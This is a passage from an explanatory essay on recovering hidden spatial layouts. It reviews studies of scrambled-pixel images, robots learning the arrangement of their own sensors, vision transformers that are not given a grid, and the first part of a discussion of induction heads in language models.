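Le Roux and colleagues also set their method to produce a two-dimensional map. They thought they could probably have inferred the number of dimensions from the data, since the first two were dominant. *Inferring Local Structure from Pairwise Correlations* (Rahman and Nemenman, 2023) tested this directly on images of 50 by 50 pixels.

Rahman and Nemenman trained on 40,000 synthetic images, each a blank canvas with opaque discs of various sizes covering up to about half the area. They shuffled the 2,500 pixels of every image in the same way, computed the correlations and converted them to distances with a different formula, e to the power of minus the correlation. They made the map with t-SNE, an algorithm that preserves short distances more faithfully than long ones. They chose it because strong correlations are well measured while weak ones are mostly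 noise, but they say other methods would also have worked.

They measured success by taking every pair of pixels and correlating the true distance with the distance on the recovered map. With the full training set the result was nearly perfect. With only 157 images it was still above 0.9, although the images contain more than three million pairs of pixels. (This figure isn't comparable with Le Roux and colleagues' error in pixels.)

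Rahman and Nemenman's explanation is that the method needs only a few reliable neighbours for each pixel. Their estimate of how many it can trust comes from random matrix theory. If N pixels were completely independent, a sample of T images would still produce some accidental correlations, and the eigenvalues of the correlation table would reach

λ₊ = σ² (1 + √(N/T))²

where σ² is the variance of a single pixel. Eigenvalues above this limit probably reflect real structure. With 40,000 images the limit is 1.56σ², and with 157 it rises to about 25σ², so far fewer eigenvalues pass. The number that pass is a good setting for how many neighbours t-SNE should consider, and at 157 images it was below 30. Once each pixel has a place relative to its neighbours, the overlapping neighbourhoods fix the whole map, much as the shortest paths do in Isomap.

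To find the number of dimensions, they made maps in one, two, three and four dimensions and measured how much each map distorted the distances. Adding a second dimension reduced the distortion under every setting they tried. In three and four dimensions, the result depended heavily on a setting that controls how tightly the points clump together at the start of the calculation. Their rule is therefore to use the largest number of dimensions that keeps distortion low at every value of that setting, which here was two.

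They describe this as recovering the dimension with no assumptions about the structure of the data. That is a bit too strong, because the method needs correlations to weaken with distance, and they warn that t-SNE doesn't work well in many dimensions.

Rahman and Nemenman also applied the positions they had learned from the discs to 5,000 pictures of landscapes, faces and animals that had been shuffled in the same way, and the unscrambled examples they show are easy to recognise. The correlations in these pictures differ from those in the disc images and vary more between pixel pairs the same distance apart. Recovering a network's pixel order may therefore not require its original training images, but it does require some images that have gone through the same shuffle.

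### What correlations cannot settle

Rotating or mirroring a layout leaves every distance unchanged, so a method that uses only distances can't distinguish the versions. A square grid has eight versions, four rotations and their mirror images. A person can pick the one in which the digits are upright and not mirrored, but this check may not be possible with unfamiliar data. The map also has no labels. In the sound experiment, the correlations don't show which axis is time and which is pitch, or that the numbers come from music.

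The methods rest on three assumptions:

- Correlation depends fairly smoothly on distance. The blank borders of MNIST break this assumption, because pixels at opposite edges behave alike.
- The layout has few dimensions. Rahman and Nemenman point out that in much real data the number varies from place to place or is hard to define at all.
- The order is the same in every image. If each image had its own random shuffle, every pair of columns would have the same correlation on average, and there would be nothing to make a map from.

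They also assume that each column still holds one intact pixel. If every column mixed many pixels, plain correlations would no longer show which pixels were neighbours, a problem that returns with hidden units. *Blind Recovery of Latent Domains via Unsupervised Symmetry Discovery* (Efe and Ozakin, 2026) relaxes this condition by assuming more about the images. It trains a small network to find a transformation that behaves like sliding the image sideways or up and down, on the assumption that sliding an image should leave its statistics the same and that values at different places should depend on each other as little as possible. This recovered layouts even when each measurement combined many positions. It also recovered MNIST digits after the individual bits encoding pixel brightness were shuffled, which spreads each pixel over several unrelated columns. The method still can't determine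 which axis is which or which way each one points.

### Whether a recovered layout is good enough to use

Le Roux and colleagues did not train a classifier on their rebuilt images, but several later studies tested whether a layout recovered from data is useful. Vialatte, Gripon and Coppin (2017), in *Learning Local Receptive Fields and their Weight Sharing Scheme on Graphs*, shuffled the pixels of MNIST and listed 25 likely neighbours for each pixel, using only the covariances (correlations before scaling). They then built a layer that combines each pixel with its listed neighbours, a rough substitute for convolution, and compared it with other first layers in the same small network:

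| First layer | Pixel order | Errors on test digits |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Original | 0.87% |
| Convolutional | Shuffled | 1.39% |
| Fully connected | Shuffled | 1.44% |
| Neighbours found from covariances | Shuffled | 0.96% |

Using the recovered neighbours restored more than four fifths of the accuracy that the convolutional network lost when the images were scrambled. The fully connected network trained on the same 60,000 images, far more than are needed to find the layout, and still did worse. So the data contained the layout, but ordinary training didn't make full use of it. Rahman and Nemenman suggest that better training algorithms could, and that fully connected networks would then be at only a small disadvantage.

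*Unsupervised Deep Haar Scattering on Graphs* (2014) grouped the pixels of scrambled digit images using the data alone, then compared the groups with the original grid. Every group of up to eight pixels formed a connected patch on that grid, not counting pixels that are always blank.

With larger colour images, even a rough layout is very useful. *URLOST* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shuffled the pixels of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and grouped them into 64 clusters by how much information they share. A model then learned, without labels, to fill in missing clusters from the others. A linear probe on its activations identified the object in 86.4% of images. With random groups of pixels instead of these clusters, accuracy fell to 55.7%. A convolutional network trained by another label-free method reached 90.7% on the original photographs and 47.9% on the shuffled ones.

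The same idea extends to data whose true layout is unknown. *Deep Convolutional Networks on Graph-Structured Data* (2015) estimated a graph of related variables in text and biological data and ran a form of convolution on it. These networks matched or beat large fully connected ones while using fewer parameters.

This counts against the third premise, that an inspector cannot recover missing structure with little effort, at least when the missing structure is a fixed pixel order. The inspector needs a standard algorithm and perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand images in the network's input order, and doesn't need to look inside the network. They can then arrange a first-layer unit's weights by the recovered pixel positions, instead of viewing them in the scrambled order, where they look like static.

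It is less certain how clear the drawing would be. An edge filter three pixels wide has its dark and bright columns only two pixels apart, so an average error of 1.13 pixels could blur them together. But a map that is slightly stretched overall could have the same average error and still keep all the neighbours in place, so the columns would remain visible. The connected patches in the Haar scattering work suggest that neighbours often stay together, though a connected patch can still have its pixels in the wrong order. None of these studies used a recovered layout to redraw a scrambled network's weights and asked people whether they could read them.

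Yun and colleagues came close to this problem. In one experiment, they cut photographs into patches and shuffled the pixels within each patch differently. The model's first-layer weights looked different for every patch, but they showed similar patterns once the researchers undid the shuffles. The researchers could see that the model had learned to compensate for the shuffles because they knew what the shuffles were. They write that this visual check was not possible for the fully shuffled photographs.

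Larger inputs take more time and memory, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of pixels. Yun and colleagues say their program could become too slow above about 10,000 inputs, though they expect a version for graphics processors to fix this. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 1.3 billion pairs. Storing one correlation for each takes around five gigabytes of memory, much less than training a large model takes.

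In most of these experiments, the researchers had scrambled the images themselves, so they could compare the map with the true grid. An inspector faced with an unknown layout has no true grid to use. The closest test of that situation is work on robots that must figure out how their own sensors are arranged.

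## Robots with unknown sensors

Pierce and Kuipers (1997), in *Map Learning with Uninterpreted Sensors and Effectors*, gave a program control of a simulated robot without telling it what the sensors measured or what the motors did. The program received 29 numbers at a time and sent back two. It started with only the length of each list and a guarantee that nothing would change while both outgoing numbers were zero.

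The robot moved around a 6-by-4-metre room. Twenty-four of its sensors formed a ring, and each measured the distance to the nearest object in its direction, up to one metre. One of these sensors was broken and always gave the same value. The other five readings came from a battery gauge and a compass with four separate outputs. Two control numbers set the speeds of the robot's left and right treads, as on a tank.

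### Grouping and placing the sensors

The program started by wandering. It picked a random pair of motor values, held them for one second and picked again, and after five minutes it had 3,000 readings from every sensor. It then compared each pair of sensors in two ways:

d₁ = average of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all moments

d₂ = ½ Σ |hᵢ − hⱼ| over 50 ranges of values

Here x is a sensor's reading and h is the share of time the reading spends in a given range, so d₂ compares two histograms. Both d₁ and d₂ are low for neighbouring distance sensors. d₂ would be high between a touch sensor that gives only 0 or 1 and a distance sensor, whose readings are spread out. The average difference d₁ is used here as correlation was used for scrambled photographs.

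Two sensors counted as similar if, on both measures, the distance between them was less than twice the distance from either one to its closest match. Sensors on opposite sides of the ring rarely agree, so the program also linked them through the sensors in between. If A resembled B and B resembled C, all three went into one group. The program put the ring's 23 working distance sensors in one group but left the other six numbers separate, even though four of them came from one compass.

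It placed the sensors by looking for positions whose distances matched d₁. It used multidimensional scaling, as Le Roux and colleagues later did for pixels, and then adjusted the points to improve the fit. Scaling also shows how much of the variation each added dimension accounts for, and that amount dropped most after the second dimension. The resulting map was a ring with a gap at the broken sensor. When Pierce and Kuipers replaced the distance sensors with a 5-by-5 camera that slid over a photograph of the Oregon coast, the same steps recovered a two-dimensional grid.

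Neither measure depends on the order of the readings, so shuffling the 3,000 moments would give the same map. Up to this point, an unordered set of still images would have been enough.

### Finding out what the motors do

Once the sensors have positions, the program can measure movement across them. At each point of the map it computes, in simplified form,

v = −Eₜ · Eₚ

where Eₜ is how fast the reading changes over time and Eₚ is how steeply readings rise across the map. Suppose that readings rise towards the right and the reading here is falling. Then v points right, because the lower values on the left are moving in. Without the map there would be no Eₚ, so this stage depends on the layout.

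The program tried many combinations of motor values, each in many parts of the room, and averaged the movement that followed each one. It then used principal component analysis, which finds a few patterns that can be added together to reproduce a larger set. The strongest pattern was a rotation and the next was forward motion. The motor values that best produced them were (−0.66, 0.74) for turning and (0.74, 0.68) for advancing, close to the exact answers of opposite and equal tread speeds, respectively. Neither motor signal corresponds to turning or advancing, since running one tread alone drives the robot in an arc. Each movement corresponds to a direction in the space of motor values rather than to one of its axes, just as features in a transformer's residual stream correspond to directions rather than single coordinates.

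In the next stage, the program built quantities out of the sensor values and tested which ones it could predict and control. The useful one was the smallest reading in a stretch of the ring, which a person would call the distance to a nearby wall. Turning the robot did not change this reading. Moving forward made it fall at the front of the ring and rise at the back, and had no effect at the side. These effects were enough for the program to build control laws. The robot approached a wall until the reading reached a set value, then moved forward with the wall at its side, turning slightly whenever the reading drifted. Control laws learned in a T-shaped room also worked in an empty rectangular one.

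Correlations between distance sensors could not have shown any of this, because they show that two sensors are neighbours but not that driving forward lowers the reading of one of them. The program's random choice of motor values also mattered. A robot that already follows walls turns because a reading has changed, so it is hard to separate a turn's effects from its causes in a record of the robot's behaviour.

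Pierce and Kuipers cite a mathematical version of this difference. It concerns machines that have a limited number of internal states and move between them according to their inputs. Finding the smallest such machine that fits a fixed record of inputs and outputs is NP-complete, so no known efficient method always works. If the learner can choose the inputs, an efficient method exists, though the one they describe also needs someone to supply counterexamples to wrong guesses.

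### Comparing different kinds of sensor

Average differences make sense only if the sensors share a scale. Correlation works across different scales but can miss a dependence. Suppose one sensor reports whether a robot's head points left (−1), straight ahead (0) or right (1), each a third of the time, and another reports only whether the head is turned (1) or not (0). The first sensor's reading determines the second's, yet their correlation is zero because left and right cancel out.

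Olsson, Nehaniv and Polani, in *Measuring Informational Distances Between Sensors and Sensor Integration*, use a measure that catches such cases:

d(X, Y) = H(X|Y) + H(Y|X)

H(X|Y) is the conditional entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify X once Y is known. In the example, H(Y|X) is 0. The head is turned two thirds of the time, and specifying the direction then takes one more bit, so H(X|Y) and the distance are both 0.67 bits. Two unrelated sensors with the same frequencies would be 2.50 bits apart.

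They tested the measure on a Sony AIBO, a robot dog, which sat on a desk and moved its head in eight directions. They reduced the camera image to 8 by 8 pixels and treated the red, green and blue value of each pixel as separate sensors, 192 in all. The error below is the average mismatch between true and recovered distances, where 0 is perfect and random placement gives about 0.52:

| Distance measure | Red sensors only | All three colours |
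|---|---|---|
| Average absolute difference | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| 1 minus squared correlation | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Information distance | 0.07 | 0.12 |

With one colour, the simple difference worked as well as the information distance. With all three, the simple difference recovered some of the layout within each colour but kept the colours apart. Only the information distance grouped the red, green and blue sensors of the same pixel together.

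Olsson and colleagues explain this by saying that the information distance can capture nonlinear relations. They may be right, but their mapping method tried to match every distance as measured, and a method that relied on short distances, as Isomap does, might have narrowed the gap.

The information distance also has drawbacks. To compute it, the program has to sort readings into bins and count how often each pair of values occurs together, so the result depends on the choice of bins. Adapting the bins to each sensor's recent readings cut the error from 0.12 to 0.09. Sensors that hardly vary have almost no entropy, so any two of them come out close together even if they are unrelated, much like pixels in the blank borders of handwritten digit images.

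The values need no order, which helps with more unusual inputs. If two sensors carry the same information in different codes, the distance between them is zero. Olsson, Nehaniv and Polani built on this in *From Unknown Sensors and Actuators to Actions Grounded in Sensorimotor Perceptions*. Their physical robot made random movements, mapped its sensors, learned how its motor settings affected them, and then performed basic visually guided movement.

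### How movement affects the map

Peters and Drake (2000), in *Jigsaw*, describe an algorithm that updates its map continuously from video. It picks two pixels, takes the difference b between their current readings and turns it into an estimated distance:

a = −ln(1 − b/μ) / λ

where μ is the difference to expect between unrelated pixels and λ only sets the scale. If the two points are further apart than *a* on the map, the algorithm moves them slightly together, and if they are closer, it moves them apart. Then it picks another pair. It never stops, so Peters and Drake expect it to keep up with sensors that slowly shift or a lens that changes focus.

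The accuracy of the map depended heavily on the choice of video. The error measure is 0 for a perfect map and was about 0.79 for the random starting positions. It fell to 0.04 after 500 million steps on artificial video of rectangles that often ran off the edge of the frame, but rose to 1.00 when every rectangle stayed inside the frame. In that case the edges of the frame nearly always showed the same background, so the algorithm pulled opposite edges together and turned the map inside out. A documentary about Noam Chomsky caused a similar problem, with a final error of 0.53, because camera operators put people in the middle of the picture. In video from a hand-held camera pointed with no regard for composition, pixels near the edges were not unusually alike.

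The accuracy of a robot's sensor map can also depend on how the robot moves. In *Sensor Map Discovery for Developing Robots*, Stober, Fishgold and Kuipers (2009) mapped 16 simulated sonar sensors while the robot moved in three different ways. The error was 0.51 when it followed a simple fixed rule, 0.27 when it avoided obstacles and 0.20 when it moved at random. Purposeful behaviour often keeps readings steady. For example, a robot that stays in the middle of a corridor keeps its left and right readings equal, which makes opposite sensors look alike. Recording a capable agent only during its normal work may therefore produce a worse map than feeding it varied inputs.

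Movement can also determine a map's scale and orientation, which distances alone cannot. Stober and colleagues simulated a retina with its sensors crowded towards the centre, using images from a real camera that could turn and tilt. For each sensor, the system learned which camera movement would bring a spot of light from that sensor's position to the centre. The reverse of that movement gives the sensor's position, in units of camera movement. This rules out a mirrored map, because it would send the camera the wrong way.

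### Where the methods needed help

The researchers made several choices that a program with an unknown body would have to make for itself. Peters and Drake set the number of dimensions to two. Pierce and Kuipers' program could estimate the number, but they still fixed their maps at two dimensions. This mattered in a room only half a metre wide, where opposite distance sensors often gave similar readings. The estimate rose to four dimensions, and the two-dimensional map was no longer a ring. The program then identified three basic movements for a robot that has two, and nothing in the procedure flagged the mistake.

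They also chose the kinds of quantity that the program could build from its sensor readings, and these suited a ring of distance sensors. For the camera robot they would have had to add others, such as filters for two-dimensional images. The control laws came from templates written in advance. Even with the right sensors, the program did not learn to follow walls in a circular room, because it looked for situations in which moving forward did not change the distance to the wall, and there are none along a curved wall.

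Researchers must also choose a method for making the map. Stober and colleagues compared six methods on six sets of sensor data, and none was best on every set. For a real laser scanner with 180 readings in a semicircle, Isomap had an error of 0.132, compared with 0.009 for classical multidimensional scaling. Isomap did worse because it measures distance along the row of sensors, which loses the row's curve. For a camera grid, Isomap did better, with an error of 0.036 compared with 0.159 for classical scaling. Judging the maps required knowing the true arrangement of the sensors, as it did with the scrambled photographs.

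### An inspector in the program's place

These results are further evidence against the premise that missing structure takes a lot of effort to recover, at least for an agent's inputs and outputs. Less than half an hour of simulated wandering was enough to work out both motor signals and how the distance sensors were arranged, although the robot was simple and its sensors had no noise.

An inspector who can change a network's activations could run a similar experiment inside the network. Changing one value and observing the effects is like sending a motor command, and activation patching in language models already works this way. The inspector also has some advantages over the program. A robot can't easily return to exactly the same state to try a different command, but a network can run twice on the same input with a single value changed. The inspector can also see the robot's surroundings.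 The program learned only that a certain number falls as the robot advances, whereas a person who sees the robot approaching a wall can interpret that number as a distance.

The parallel weakens as the number of signals grows. Pierce and Kuipers found that 32 combinations were enough for two motor signals, partly because they assumed that the signals' effects roughly add up. A large network has thousands of activations in each layer, and changing two of them together may do something that neither change does alone. The robot could also only reach places that exist in the room. Editing an activation may put a network into a state that no input would produce, and its behaviour there can be a poor guide to what it normally does.

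The program also had a map that showed the effects of its commands. It distinguished turning from advancing by how readings moved around the ring. An inspector who changes a value deep inside a network and looks at the next layer sees only more unlabelled numbers change, and these may have no layout to recover. The experiment is much easier to interpret when the effect reaches something the inspector can already read, such as an agent's movements or the text it writes.

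## Vision models that are not given a grid

Le Roux and colleagues recovered a layout from images alone, without looking inside any network. Some image models have to learn without a built-in grid, and an inspector can also look for a layout inside these models after training.

Most of these models are transformers. An attention layer adds up information from all tokens, and the order of the terms doesn't affect a sum, so the layer on its own treats neighbouring pixels no differently from distant ones. Any information about the layout has to come from numbers attached to the tokens or from training.

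### The Perceiver and permuted ImageNet

*Perceiver* (Jaegle, Gimeno and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer that takes in all 50,176 pixels of a 224-by-224 image without cutting it into patches. Ordinary attention would compare every pixel with every other, which would take about 2.5 billion comparisons per layer. The Perceiver instead has 512 vectors of its own, called latents, and each latent draws information from all the pixels through cross-attention, which takes about 26 million comparisons. The latents then exchange information with one another in ordinary transformer layers. The best version repeats this cycle eight times.

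Each pixel arrives with its colour and a description of its position. The description consists of the two coordinates, scaled to run from −1 to 1, and a set of waves computed from each one:

sin(πf₁x), cos(πf₁x), sin(πf₂x), cos(πf₂x), …

Each pixel becomes a list of 261 numbers, made up of its three colour values, its coordinates, and Fourier features that encode each coordinate at 64 frequencies. The coordinates and Fourier features give the network information about the grid, but as part of the input, which the network can learn to use or ignore.

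To measure how much different networks relied on a grid in their architecture, Jaegle and colleagues shuffled the pixels of ImageNet in the same way for every image. They did this after attaching the position numbers, so each pixel carried its true coordinates to its new place. Accuracy was as follows:

| Model | Ordinary pixels | Shuffled pixels |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.5% | 39.4% |
| ViT-B | 76.7% | 61.7% |
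| Perceiver, Fourier features | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| Perceiver, learned positions | 70.9% | 70.9% |

ResNet-50 consists almost entirely of convolutions, which after the shuffle combined pixels from all over the picture. ViT-B, a vision transformer, cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and multiplies every patch by the same weights. That first step is a convolution, but the later layers use attention, which may be why ViT-B lost less accuracy. The shuffle changes only the order in which the Perceiver adds up its inputs.

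The model in the last row also lacks the coordinates. Each pixel instead gets 128 numbers that start out random and change during training. This version used a single cross-attention step, because training with eight was unstable. A Perceiver with Fourier features and a single step reached 76.7%, so most of the drop in accuracy probably comes from the missing coordinates. The grid still had some influence on this version, because its training images included crops and other altered copies.

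### Why the attention maps look like tartan

Cross-attention computes a score for every pair of latent and pixel. Jaegle and colleagues mapped one latent's 50,176 scores onto the image grid. For a photograph of a dog, many maps from the first cross-attention step clearly show the dog. The maps from later steps show stripes of various widths crossing at right angles.

One could take this to mean that the network first finds the dog and then scans the picture in a regular pattern. The arithmetic suggests something simpler. A score is the dot product of a vector computed from the latent and a vector computed linearly from the pixel's 261 numbers. If we ignore a rescaling step, it therefore splits into three parts:

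score(x, y) = A(colour at x, y) + B(x) + C(y)

A is a weighted sum of the red, green and blue values, so on its own it gives a single-colour copy of the photograph. B is mostly a sum of waves across the picture and gives vertical stripes, while C gives horizontal ones. Every map from this design therefore combines a copy of the photograph with both sets of stripes, in proportions that depend on the weights. The same would be true of an untrained network.

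In the first step the latents have received nothing from the image, so A, B and C are the same for every photograph. A pixel's score then depends only on its own colour and position. The dog stands out if its colour differs from the background, so the map is not evidence that the network has recognised a dog. The map resembles the outline drawings that Adebayo and colleagues got from random convolutional filters, which also came from the input and the architecture.

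Jaegle and colleagues attribute the plaid "at least in part" to the Fourier features, because it is absent from networks with learned positions. In those networks, a separate number for each pixel replaces B(x) + C(y), and these numbers need not form stripes. But the comparison is incomplete, because the network with learned positions has only one cross-attention step and so no later maps. Learning can also produce wave-like position patterns, as Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in DINOv2, a patch-based model that learns its position vectors (*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers*).

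Anyone inspecting the model needs to know the pixel order to draw any of these maps, because in shuffled order both the dog and the plaid would look like static.

### Single pixels as tokens

Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024), in *An Image Is Worth More Than 16×16 Patches*, reduced the patches of a vision transformer to one pixel each. Every pixel became a token, with a position vector that started out random. They shrank the ImageNet photographs to a much lower resolution to keep the cost down, and compared the result with transformers of the same size that used patches of 2 by 2:

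| Model size | 2-by-2 patches | Single pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 72.9% | 74.1% |
| Base | 75.7% | 76.1% |
| Large | 75.6% | 76.9% |

The single-pixel models also did better on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and at estimating how far away things are in a picture, which should depend more on spatial relations.

Single pixels give four times as many tokens, so these models do much more computation, which could explain some of the gain. When Nguyen and colleagues held the number of tokens fixed, single pixels were the worst choice, because the image then had to be tiny. A base-size model with 16-by-16 patches reached 82.8% on full-size images. Nguyen and colleagues therefore present single pixels as a way to study locality, not as a practical design.

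Shrinking a photograph also blends neighbouring pixels, which could bring in some information about the grid. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues instead kept some of the original pixels and discarded the rest. The base single-pixel model lost half a percentage point, while the patch model lost more than five.

These networks evidently learned to use the layout, but that doesn't show where in the network the layout is represented or whether a person can find it there. The position vectors are the natural place to look. Nguyen and colleagues say in their main text that they provide pictures of these vectors, but their appendix shows other measurements. In the early layers, attention from a pixel tended to cover a smaller area than in the patch model, which suggests that the network had learned which pixels lie close together. In the first layer, this area was often some distance from the pixel.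 Attention from the central pixel separated the object from its background within the first four layers. All of these measurements use the true grid to compute distances or draw maps.

*Long Range Arena* (2020) directly compares the position vectors in a transformer trained on small grey photographs with one token per pixel. It measures the cosine similarity of each pair of vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. Pixels that are closer together in the image have more similar vectors, although this pattern is clearer vertically than horizontally. *Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure* (2022) also finds the learned spatial pattern in a table of dot products between position vectors.

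Such a table could replace the correlations between pixels that Le Roux and colleagues used. An inspector who had the model's weights, but no images and no pixel order, could turn the similarities into distances and run Isomap on them to map the pixels. This would need even less information than recovering the order from data. *Long Range Arena* displays its similarities on the known grid, so it doesn't show how accurate such a map would be. The weaker horizontal signal would probably distort it.

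### What a patch needs from the grid

Nguyen and colleagues also tested how much a normal vision transformer depends on its patches. They swapped pairs of pixels in full-size images, using the same swaps for every image, before dividing the pixels into tokens of 256:

| Pairs swapped | Share of all pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 82.8% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 81.9% |
| 10,000 | 40% | 80.5% |
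| 20,000 | 80% | 77.5% |
| 25,000 | 99.6% | 57.6% |

The model's accuracy stayed surprisingly high until almost every pixel had moved. Without its position vectors, the unshuffled model had no information about how the patches were arranged, yet its accuracy fell only to 81.2%. Accuracy in this model depended far more on the grid of pixels inside each patch than on the grid of patches.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that weight sharing explains why a shuffle is so harmful here, while single pixels work well with no given layout. A vision transformer multiplies every token by the same weights. Pixels in ordinary patches are always arranged the same way, so one set of weights can detect an edge in any patch. After a full shuffle, each token contains pixels scattered in a different pattern, and no single set of weights suits them all. Single-pixel tokens avoid this problem because they have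 no internal arrangement to disturb.

They offer this as a hypothesis, but results from Yun and colleagues support it. Their method, URLOST, gives each group of related pixels its own first-layer weights. When all groups shared one set, accuracy on shuffled photographs fell from 86.4% to 80.7%. In the experiment that shuffled each patch differently, it fell from 87.6% to 81.4%. Separate weights let the network learn a different correction for each group, though they add some parameters.

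Yun and colleagues also found that a layout can matter for the training task, even when the architecture doesn't need one. They trained a single-pixel transformer to fill in hidden pixels, and a linear probe on its activations identified the object in 56.7% of images, whether or not they were shuffled. They attribute this to hidden pixels being too easy to guess. A blend of a pixel's neighbours is nearly right, so the network learns little about objects. Hiding groups of related pixels makes the task harder and more useful, but requires finding those groups first.

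URLOST's groups were also useful for data with no known grid. One dataset came from more than 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice looking at photographs. The task was to match two responses to the same photograph, and URLOST's activations gave the right match 78.8% of the time, compared with 73.9% for the raw recordings. Another dataset contained 1,773 measurements of gene activity per cancer patient, and accuracy in identifying the type of cancer rose from 91.7% to 94.9%.

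### Local filters without convolution

A fully connected network has neither patches nor position vectors, so any layout it learns must be in its weights. *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* shows that whether it learns one depends on a particular property of the images. The network in the experiments had 100 hidden units and sorted synthetic 28-by-28-pixel images into two classes, which differed in how far apart two pixels could be and still have related values. After training, it classified more than 98% of the images correctly. About half of its units had their large weights in one small area of the image, and the weights of the rest formed wave patterns across the whole image.

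A control experiment used images with the same pairwise pixel correlations as the originals but no further structure. These images looked blurry, whereas the originals had sharp edges. The network was only slightly less accurate on them, but none of its units became local. Le Roux and colleagues showed that pairwise correlations are enough to recover the order of scrambled pixels, so the control images contained the layout too, but the network didn't represent it with small patches of weights.

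The paper explains this with a simplified network of one unit. In outline, its weights w change at the rate

a · Cw + b · T(w, w, w)

where C is the table of pairwise covariances and T describes how groups of four pixels vary together beyond what the pairs already explain. T is zero for the control images. If the calculation leaves out the second term, the weights spread out in waves and never become local.

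To measure how concentrated a unit's weights are, the paper uses

IPR = Σ wᵢ⁴ / (Σ wᵢ²)²

If a unit has equal weights on n pixels and zeros elsewhere, the score is 1/n, which is 0.11 for nine pixels and about 0.001 for all 784. The sums don't depend on the order of the pixels, so an inspector without the grid could still find the units that rely on only a few inputs. The score doesn't measure whether those inputs are neighbours, and it is equally low for a wave and for noise, so the inspector needs to recover the layout to distinguish these cases.

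Local filters may also fail to appear. The paper notes that fully connected networks trained on ordinary image classification do not develop a convolutional structure on their own. The local weights in *Scaling MLPs* are only part of that structure, because a convolutional network also applies the same filter across the whole image.

### Labelling the features of vision transformers

High accuracy without a grid doesn't mean that people can understand the network. The largest study of features in vision transformers, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025), is encouraging, although its models still use patches. The models were DINOv2, which learned without labels, CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, and a transformer trained on labelled photographs. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream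 of each layer and labelled about 6,600 of the resulting features by hand, 200 per layer.

Before labelling the features, the researchers tested whether people could interpret them. Raters saw the images and patches that most activated a feature or a single neuron, without knowing which it was. Both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field found features easier to interpret than neurons in every layer. Features in the middle layers were the hardest to interpret, and some seemed to respond to things like the gap between two objects.

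The features included curve detectors. Each responded to curves at a particular angle, and together they covered all angles, much like the curve detectors in InceptionV1. They also formed in a similar way, with features for colour contrast combining into line detectors, and these combining into curve detectors. *Zoom In* had found curve detectors only in convolutional networks, so this is evidence that they don't require a network built from convolutions throughout. But a vision transformer still receives small pieces of the image intact and applies the same weights to each, so it isn't clear whether curve detectors would form in a model given no grid structure at all.

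The patches also affect what the features detect. One feature in the first layer responds to an L-shaped corner when the corner lines up with the grid of patches, but not when it falls across several patches. Someone who didn't know about the patches would struggle to explain this.

Kim and colleagues also found position detectors. In early layers, these respond to a particular row, column or patch regardless of what the image shows, and in deeper layers they respond to more diffuse areas. Position detectors are easy to recognise if you can plot their average activation on the grid of patches. Without the grid, a feature that responds to one row would look like it responds to 14 unrelated tokens.

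Much of the study doesn't depend on the layout, though. To trace circuits, Kim and colleagues averaged each feature's activation over all the patches in an image, which discards its position. They did this partly because keeping hundreds of patches separate would make the circuits too large for a person to follow. In the transformer trained on labelled photographs, the resulting circuits accounted for about 94% of the model's output for the correct class, averaged over circuits of different sizes, compared with 61% for circuits made of single neurons. One circuit, for "freight car", included a feature for graffiti, which often appears on freight cars but doesn't define them. Removing such features made the model less likely to confuse graffiti with a freight car and hardly changed its overall accuracy.

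Doshi and colleagues offer a way to separate position from everything else. They write the activation of a token as the sum of three parts:

activation = overall average + position part + content part

The position part is a token's average activation over many images, minus the overall average. The content part is whatever is specific to the image. Computing the two parts requires knowing which token is which, but not which tokens are neighbours. Linear probes read a token's coordinates from the full activations almost perfectly in early layers, but in only about 20% of cases in the deepest layers. They did no better than chance when given only the content part.

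The position parts might therefore offer another way to recover an unknown layout, ideally from the early layers. In the transformer trained on labelled images, the spatial structure had shrunk to nearly one dimension by the middle of the network, while DINOv2 kept both dimensions for longer.

### Models trained on shuffled pixels

A brief search found no study that identifies the features or circuits of a model trained on fully shuffled pixels. Yun and colleagues come close, but their visual check of the weights required shuffling pixels only within known patches. In *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure*, an Inception network trained on shuffled photographs did not show closure, the tendency to treat fragments of a shape as if they were the complete shape. This is little evidence about whether a person could interpret such a model, because a convolutional network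 can memorise shuffled training images but doesn't generalise to new ones.

If a single-pixel transformer with learned positions has been trained on ordinary images, shuffling the pixels and reordering its position vectors to match leaves all its activations the same, apart from the order of the tokens. Training on images shuffled this way is just as likely to produce the reordered model as training on ordinary images is to produce the original, provided any cropping happens before the shuffle. A model trained on shuffled images would therefore have the same kinds of features and circuits, and an inspector would be at a disadvantage only when drawing them on a grid. Recovering the pixel order could remove most of that disadvantage.

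This argument doesn't apply to models with larger patches, where a full shuffle changes what the network can learn. It also doesn't show that the features of a single-pixel transformer are easy to understand. Labelling those features with the pixels in their normal order, as Kim and colleagues did for patch-based models, would test whether they are.

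## Token position in language models

Text has a simpler layout than a picture because its tokens form a single row in a known order. When a transformer reads "When Mary and John went to the store", a researcher can look up the vector at position 4 and see that it belongs to the word "John", which gives a first guess at what the vector represents. Researchers can also compare two runs of a model by matching position 4 in one sentence with position 4 in another.

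### Induction heads

An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues studied these heads in 34 transformers in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). In the sequence A B C A B, where each letter stands for any token, the natural continuation is C. Finding it takes two heads in different layers.

The earlier one is a previous-token head. At every position it attends one step back and copies what it finds into the residual stream:

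| Position | Token | Copied from one step back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none |
| 2 | B | A |
| 3 | C | B |
| 4 | A | C |
| 5 | B | A |

The model now predicts what follows position 5, where the current token is B. The induction head attends to the position with B in the last column, which is position 3. The token there is C, so the head raises the score of C as the next token.

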